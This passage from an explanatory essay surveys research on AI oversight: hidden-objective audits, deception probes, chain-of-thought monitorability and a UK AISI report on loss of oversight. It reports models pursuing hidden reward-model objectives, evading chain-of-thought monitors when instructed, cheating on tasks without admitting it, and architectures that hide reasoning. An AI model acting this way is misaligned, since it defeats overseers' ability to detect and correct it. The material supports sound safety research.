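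- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that an accurate system that people trust can't have human-level reasoning. In the simplest version of the proof, the system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on the question of whether G always finishes. G then runs forever if A answers yes and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

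The answer "yes" would be false, so an accurate A never gives it, and G therefore always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that G always stops, but A can't give that answer. Training a new version of A to recognise G doesn't remove the limit, because someone can write another program that asks the new version about that program.

Trust matters because the human proof begins with the assumption that A is accurate. If people trust A only because it passed 3,000 checks, their conclusion about G is no more certain than that evidence. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could give the same proof, so the advantage isn't specific to humans. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't trying to separate human reasoning from all AI.

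They extend the result to other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A itself always finishes and never enters such a state. Time limits don't avoid the problem. For any limit of $T$ steps, there is a program with a short proof that it won't finish within $T$ steps, but A has to run for almost $T$ steps before it can output that answer.

Calibration doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose an algorithm A either estimates the probability that a program will finish or abstains, and its estimates are always within 25 percentage points of the true probability. If A itself always finishes, there is still a program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 99 per cent and on which A always abstains.

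The practical consequences for a supervisor are probably small. The proof uses programs that refer to the system itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definitions also apply to every problem separately, so the theorem doesn't rule out a very low average error rate. But an assistant that is never wrong will sometimes have to abstain on questions with simple answers.

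### What auditors have found with internal access

These theorems leave open how much internal access helps with a real model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this by training a model with an objective they hid from the auditors. The model learned to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated graders used in training, even when this didn't serve the user.

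Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and the training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that researchers can try to label.

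This is encouraging evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have failed for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, so it wouldn't help a supervisor who could get only one of them decide which to request.

A larger comparison in 2026 was less favourable to internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that the models don't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs. Some tools that worked well in separate tests didn't help the agent find the hidden behaviour, perhaps because it used their results poorly.

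Internal evidence can work very well for narrower questions, such as whether a response is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In realistic tests of concealment, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. In another study they cite, probes detected that a signal associated with refusing a request fell sharply partway through the model's reasoning, which nobody could have observed from the final answer alone.

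Even probes this accurate would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probes will flag nearly all of those and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9 per cent of flagged responses will be deceptive. The probes could still help a supervisor decide which responses to check in full. If similar probes could identify wrong answers, they would violate the assumption behind Wang's theorem that internal access barely helps to measure calibration. But training and testing probes requires labelled examples, and probes trained on one kind of deception may miss another.

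### Reports that cite irrelevant evidence

An auditor who receives internal evidence also has to recognise whether it is relevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested this on 60 passages from AI policy documents. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote a report on what each passage required and cited evidence for its findings. The internal evidence described how a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage. It included labelled features from sparse autoencoders and summaries of the words the smaller model rated most likely at intermediate layers.

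The auditor's reports cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence when it had only selected quotations and notes on the passage, and 10.13 when it had internal evidence instead. Yoo then gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage, without telling it, and the reports still cited 9.65 pieces. The number of citations therefore showed almost nothing about whether the auditor had understood the evidence. Part of the increase probably came from having more to cite, since the internal packages contained about 20 items and the others about three.

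Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except on misuse, where lower is better. Misuse means overinterpreting evidence, citing too much of it or relying on irrelevant internal evidence.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
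| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence barely affected correctness but made the reports much less grounded in the passage. Supplying both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, although misuse was higher than with quotations and notes in all 60 cases. Yoo cautions that the combined set was also larger and more varied, which may explain some of the benefit.

When the auditor was given evidence from the wrong passage, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. The auditor could get the policy right by reading the passage, then support its findings with irrelevant citations. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only the conclusions would have accepted most of them.

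The auditor strongly preferred evidence that was easy to read. It cited 93 per cent of the available feature labels when they came from the right passage and 96 per cent when they came from the wrong one. In a separate experiment to find out which of the small model's activations affected its answers, altering them had only a narrow effect that depended on the prompt's wording.

Both models were small, and the task didn't require internal evidence because the passage already contained the answer. The study therefore doesn't show that internals are useless for finding hidden objectives. Its method would still be valuable in an audit for such objectives, because a supervisor could secretly give an auditor some evidence from the wrong model and see whether the auditor's report changes.

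### Chain of thought as partial access

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a supervisor some of the information that internal access might provide, in a form people can read. In a transformer, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information from late layers can return to earlier ones only through the text the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that long serial reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which acts as a working memory. The text may still omit any reasoning short enough for the model to do without writing it down.

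Users may not see the model's raw chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a summary the provider releases and from an explanation written for users. A summary can leave out doubts and corrections or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

They also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model's behaviour is monitorable if a monitor can use the chain of thought or the answer to detect a particular property, such as an error, more accurately than a simple baseline. Li, Ma and colleagues found evidence of faithfulness in a case where monitoring failed.

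The model DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security faults. When researchers removed the part of its activations associated with identifying a fault, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random parts changed the verdict in between five and 11 cases. This is modest evidence that the written step of identifying a fault reflected something that affected the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, given the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. The jury's labels matched the human labels 42 per cent of the time, whereas giving every analysis the most common label would have matched 53 per cent.

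The jury was too lenient. Across three reasoning models, it labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, often choosing "partially correct" instead. It did slightly better than the baseline when the researchers counted only whether an analysis was fully correct, but that difference could be due to chance. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well, so the material contained useful information that the jury missed.

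In another experiment, the researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but the researchers found no compact mechanism behind the change in seven analyses of the activations. A rule that used only the final answers did as well as the monitor. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the reasoning text was faithful, or that the monitor needed that text.

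A supervisor who wants to know whether a model considered something harmful needs a chain of thought that includes this information and a monitor that can recognise it. A supervisor who only has to check a written proof doesn't need a faithful chain of thought.

### Measurements of monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. To measure this, *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of acceptable behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

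In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease", with significantly lower scores across most output lengths. The decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

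OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with such instructions. It also notes that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That probably reflects some real improvement, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

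OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how often a model can change its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning text could in principle make that text less informative. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

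Only months earlier, the evidence had seemed reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a controllability figure of 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This isn't directly comparable with Astra's figure, because the test used reasoning chains of 10,000 characters and longer chains are harder to control. The study behind the report also found that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers, a common form of reinforcement learning, reduced controllability more than tenfold.

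In later work at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can instead increase controllability, as can training on text written by models. They also found that models reason better without a written chain of thought if their underlying language model predicts text more accurately, or after some changes to their architecture. Controllability and the ability to reason without a written chain of thought are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some monitoring tests.

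Looped transformers could weaken the argument that long reasoning has to appear in text. They pass information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more serial reasoning before it writes a token. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses this design. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

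Even a readable chain of thought may leave out the behaviour a supervisor is looking for. UK AISI tested models for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. Every model tested attempted to cheat, often without reasoning about it in its chain of thought, and models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

### How long current oversight may last

The UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit organisations about these trends. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) combine the interviews with a review of research and their own analysis in *Loss of Oversight*. They conclude that existing methods largely work for today's systems, but depend on properties that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. They identify more than 20 ways these properties could erode, including models recognising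 tests and reasoning or storing memories in forms people can't read.

Taylor and colleagues call methods that examine internals a promising backstop. Developers have begun to use linear probes in some products, but more advanced methods are still too immature for most safety-critical decisions. The institute therefore doesn't expect internal access to make up for a loss of readable reasoning soon. It recommends that developers preserve that reasoning while it lasts and invest in other methods.

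The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant, and about how much staged tests for misbehaviour reveal. Taylor and colleagues' forecasts cover the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. They ask only whether auditors can detect undesired behaviour in the systems of that period, which is a weaker standard than the one in scalable oversight. UK AISI adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.
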